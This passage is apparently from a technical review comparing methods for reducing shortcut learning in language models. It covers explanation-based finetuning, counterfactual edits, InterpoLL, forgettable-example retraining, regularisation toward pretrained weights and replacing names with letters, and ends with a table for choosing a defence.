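Explanation-based finetuning averages 4.6 points higher than the labelled examples, but this lead comes entirely from the cluster cue, which is the hardest to notice. On the other three cues, both methods average 82.7%, so ten labelled examples worked as well as 1,000 explanations in these single runs.

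Adding explanations to the ten examples made the repair less effective. The models had learned to answer immediately after the input, so prompting them to explain first probably conflicted with their training.

The ten examples used in the repair only have to lack the correlation, so a trainer who hasn't identified the cue could take them from the setting where the model will be used. Ludan and colleagues, however, present the repair as a test of whether knowing the cue helps. The main drawback is that every new input needs a much longer prompt.

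In *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) use a clean validation set during training. They compare the change each training example would make to the model with the change that would improve its validation results. Examples get less weight if their change points in a different direction or mostly affects the answer instead of the reasoning. For poorly aligned examples, the method also removes the part of the change that lies along the validation direction. This looks like a mistake, because that is the useful part whenever the alignment is positive.

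Their experiments used a tiny model (3.2 million parameters), 2,000 training examples and 500 clean validation examples. A trainer with 500 clean examples could also add them to the training set.

### When people can edit or mark the examples

People can rewrite an example just enough to change its label, and the trainer can add the new version to the training set. The offensive post to @TheHout might become "@TheHout women make great sports announcers", with the label "not offensive". The username stays while the label changes, so the pair contradicts the username rule. Editors, like people who write explanations, need to know the task but not the cue. An edit also gives the model a counterexample, whereas an explanation only suggests what matters. However, an edit can also change a post's length or tone, and editors' writing habits could become new artifacts.

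Marking the important words takes less work than rewriting. The usual approach adds a second term to the loss:

*L* = *L*(label) + λ*L*(explanation)

The second term measures the difference between the features a person marked and those the model appears to use. According to Tao and Shokri, this approach often fails because methods for estimating which features a model uses are unreliable, and because the two terms can conflict.

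One defence for image classifiers alternates between two goals instead of combining them in a single loss. One step trains the whole classifier on the labels. The next adjusts only an added layer, so that the features from the full image resemble those from the marked region alone. Classifiers were trained on drawings of foxes, which have triangular heads, and cats, which have round ones, then tested on plain triangles and circles. After training on 50 drawings, accuracy was 58.7% with labels alone, 61.6% with an earlier method that uses the combined loss, and 77.2% with alternating steps. With 1,000 drawings, it was 84.6%, 82.2% and 91.6%, respectively.

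These results may not carry over to language models. In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization* (2026), the main effect of supervising which words RoBERTa used was to bring them closer to the words people had marked. Disparities between demographic groups changed only slightly.

### When only the labelled data are available

Some methods look for exceptions to the shortcut in the existing training data. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* describes a method that trains a simple model that ignores word order, then selects the examples this model never learns or learns and later gets wrong. The method selected 63,390 of the 392,703 examples in MNLI. Among the selected examples, entailed hypotheses share fewer words with their premises than other hypotheses do, the reverse of the usual pattern.

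BERT was then trained on the full dataset and trained again on the selected examples. Its accuracy on HANS rose from 62.9% to 70.5%, while its accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.4% to 83.1%. When the second round used the same number of random examples instead, accuracy on HANS reached only 63.6%.

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, also use a small model to find exceptions, but they mix them into the other examples. If *f*(*xᵢ*) is the model's internal representation of an ordinary example and *f*(*xⱼ*) that of an exception with the same label, the model trains on

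*zᵢ* = (1 − λ)*f*(*xᵢ*) + λ*f*(*xⱼ*)

with λ chosen at random between 0 and 0.5. They compared this method, InterpoLL, with nine others, using BERT on NLI, fact-checking and pairs of questions. On tests where the shortcut fails, standard finetuning averaged 50.7%, the nine other methods 61.0% to 63.2%, and InterpoLL 67.1%. InterpoLL cost only 0.4 points on ordinary test data.

None of the ten methods trains on explanations, but Kavumba and colleagues tested some of the same models. InterpoLL raised T5-Large's accuracy on HANS from 77.8% to 82.9% and T5-3B's from 78.9% to 84.5%, whereas training on explanations lowered both models' scores. The experiments used different training data and probably different parts of HANS, so this is only weak evidence that InterpoLL is the better choice for T5.

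Methods that look for exceptions to a spurious cue can do little when the cue predicts the label perfectly, as in the username experiment. Explanation-based finetuning doesn't depend on such exceptions.

*Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (Chew, Lin and colleagues, 2023) proposes a defence that needs neither exceptions to the spurious correlation nor extra data. The researchers selected Amazon reviews so that every review containing "movie" was negative. Before finetuning, the words closest to "movie" in RoBERTa's representations included "film" and "music". Afterwards, they included "flawed" and "disappointing", so the model had come to treat "movie" as a negative word.

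To prevent this, they keep the model close to its pretrained state, either by freezing it and training only a classifier on top, or by penalising changes to its parameters. With the penalty, their measure of how far the sentiment of the neighbouring words had shifted fell from 67.4 to 4.83. This approach probably wouldn't protect against usernames, because a pretrained model can already detect an "@" sign, and a classifier could use it without any change to the model underneath.

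### Rewriting inputs compared with training on reasoning

Gui and Ji come close to a direct comparison, because they tested training on reasoning and another defence both separately and together. Their method, causality-aware post-training, replaces the events in a logic question with random letters, so "Husbands set the alarm" might become "A = 1". GPT-4o-mini rewrites both the training and test questions this way.

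One study finetuned Qwen2.5-3B on 100 examples from either PrOntoQA, which tests deduction, or CLadder, which tests causal inference. The misleading questions swap events so that common sense no longer helps.

| Training | PrOntoQA, ordinary / misleading | CLadder, ordinary / misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 99.8% / 61.5% | 67.6% / 60.1% |
| Reasoning, then answer | 99.5% / 70.8% | 68.0% / 68.9% |
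| Letters, answer only | 89.0% / 83.8% | 67.2% / 64.4% |
| Letters, with reasoning | 87.5% / 82.5% | 76.0% / 78.0% |

On the misleading questions, letters helped more than reasoning on PrOntoQA but less on CLadder. Combining them gave by far the best result on CLadder but no further gain on PrOntoQA. The reasoning consists of formal steps, so explanations written by people might work less well.

Gui and Ji write that replacing names with letters lowers accuracy on ordinary questions by no more than 3 points, but they report a loss of more than 10 points on PrOntoQA. Part of that loss may be harmless, since common sense gives the right answer to ordinary questions and the letters prevent the model from using it. The method also suits only tasks where the names don't matter. Replacing the content of a social media post with letters, for example, would remove whatever made it offensive.

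### Choosing a defence

The right choice depends mostly on what the trainer knows and whether the training data contain exceptions to the cue.

| Situation | Defence to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Known cue, irrelevant to the task | Remove it from the data | Other cues remain |
| Known cue that is hard to remove | Inoculation prompting, or stating the intended and misleading rules | The shortcut may return under some prompts |
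| A few labelled examples without the correlation | Put them in the prompt | Little effect on subtle cues |
| Unknown cue with many exceptions | InterpoLL, or a second round of training on the exceptions | Slightly lower ordinary accuracy |
| Unknown cue with few or no exceptions | Explanation-based finetuning, or edits that change the label | Cost of human work, and lower accuracy if there was no strong cue |
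| Names are irrelevant to the answer | Replace them with letters | Loss of useful background knowledge |

The choice between explanations and edits is the hardest to make from existing evidence. A fair test would give each method the same hours of human work on the same skewed training set. It should include the ten-example prompt as a baseline, since that takes almost no work to prepare and matched explanations on three of the four cues.
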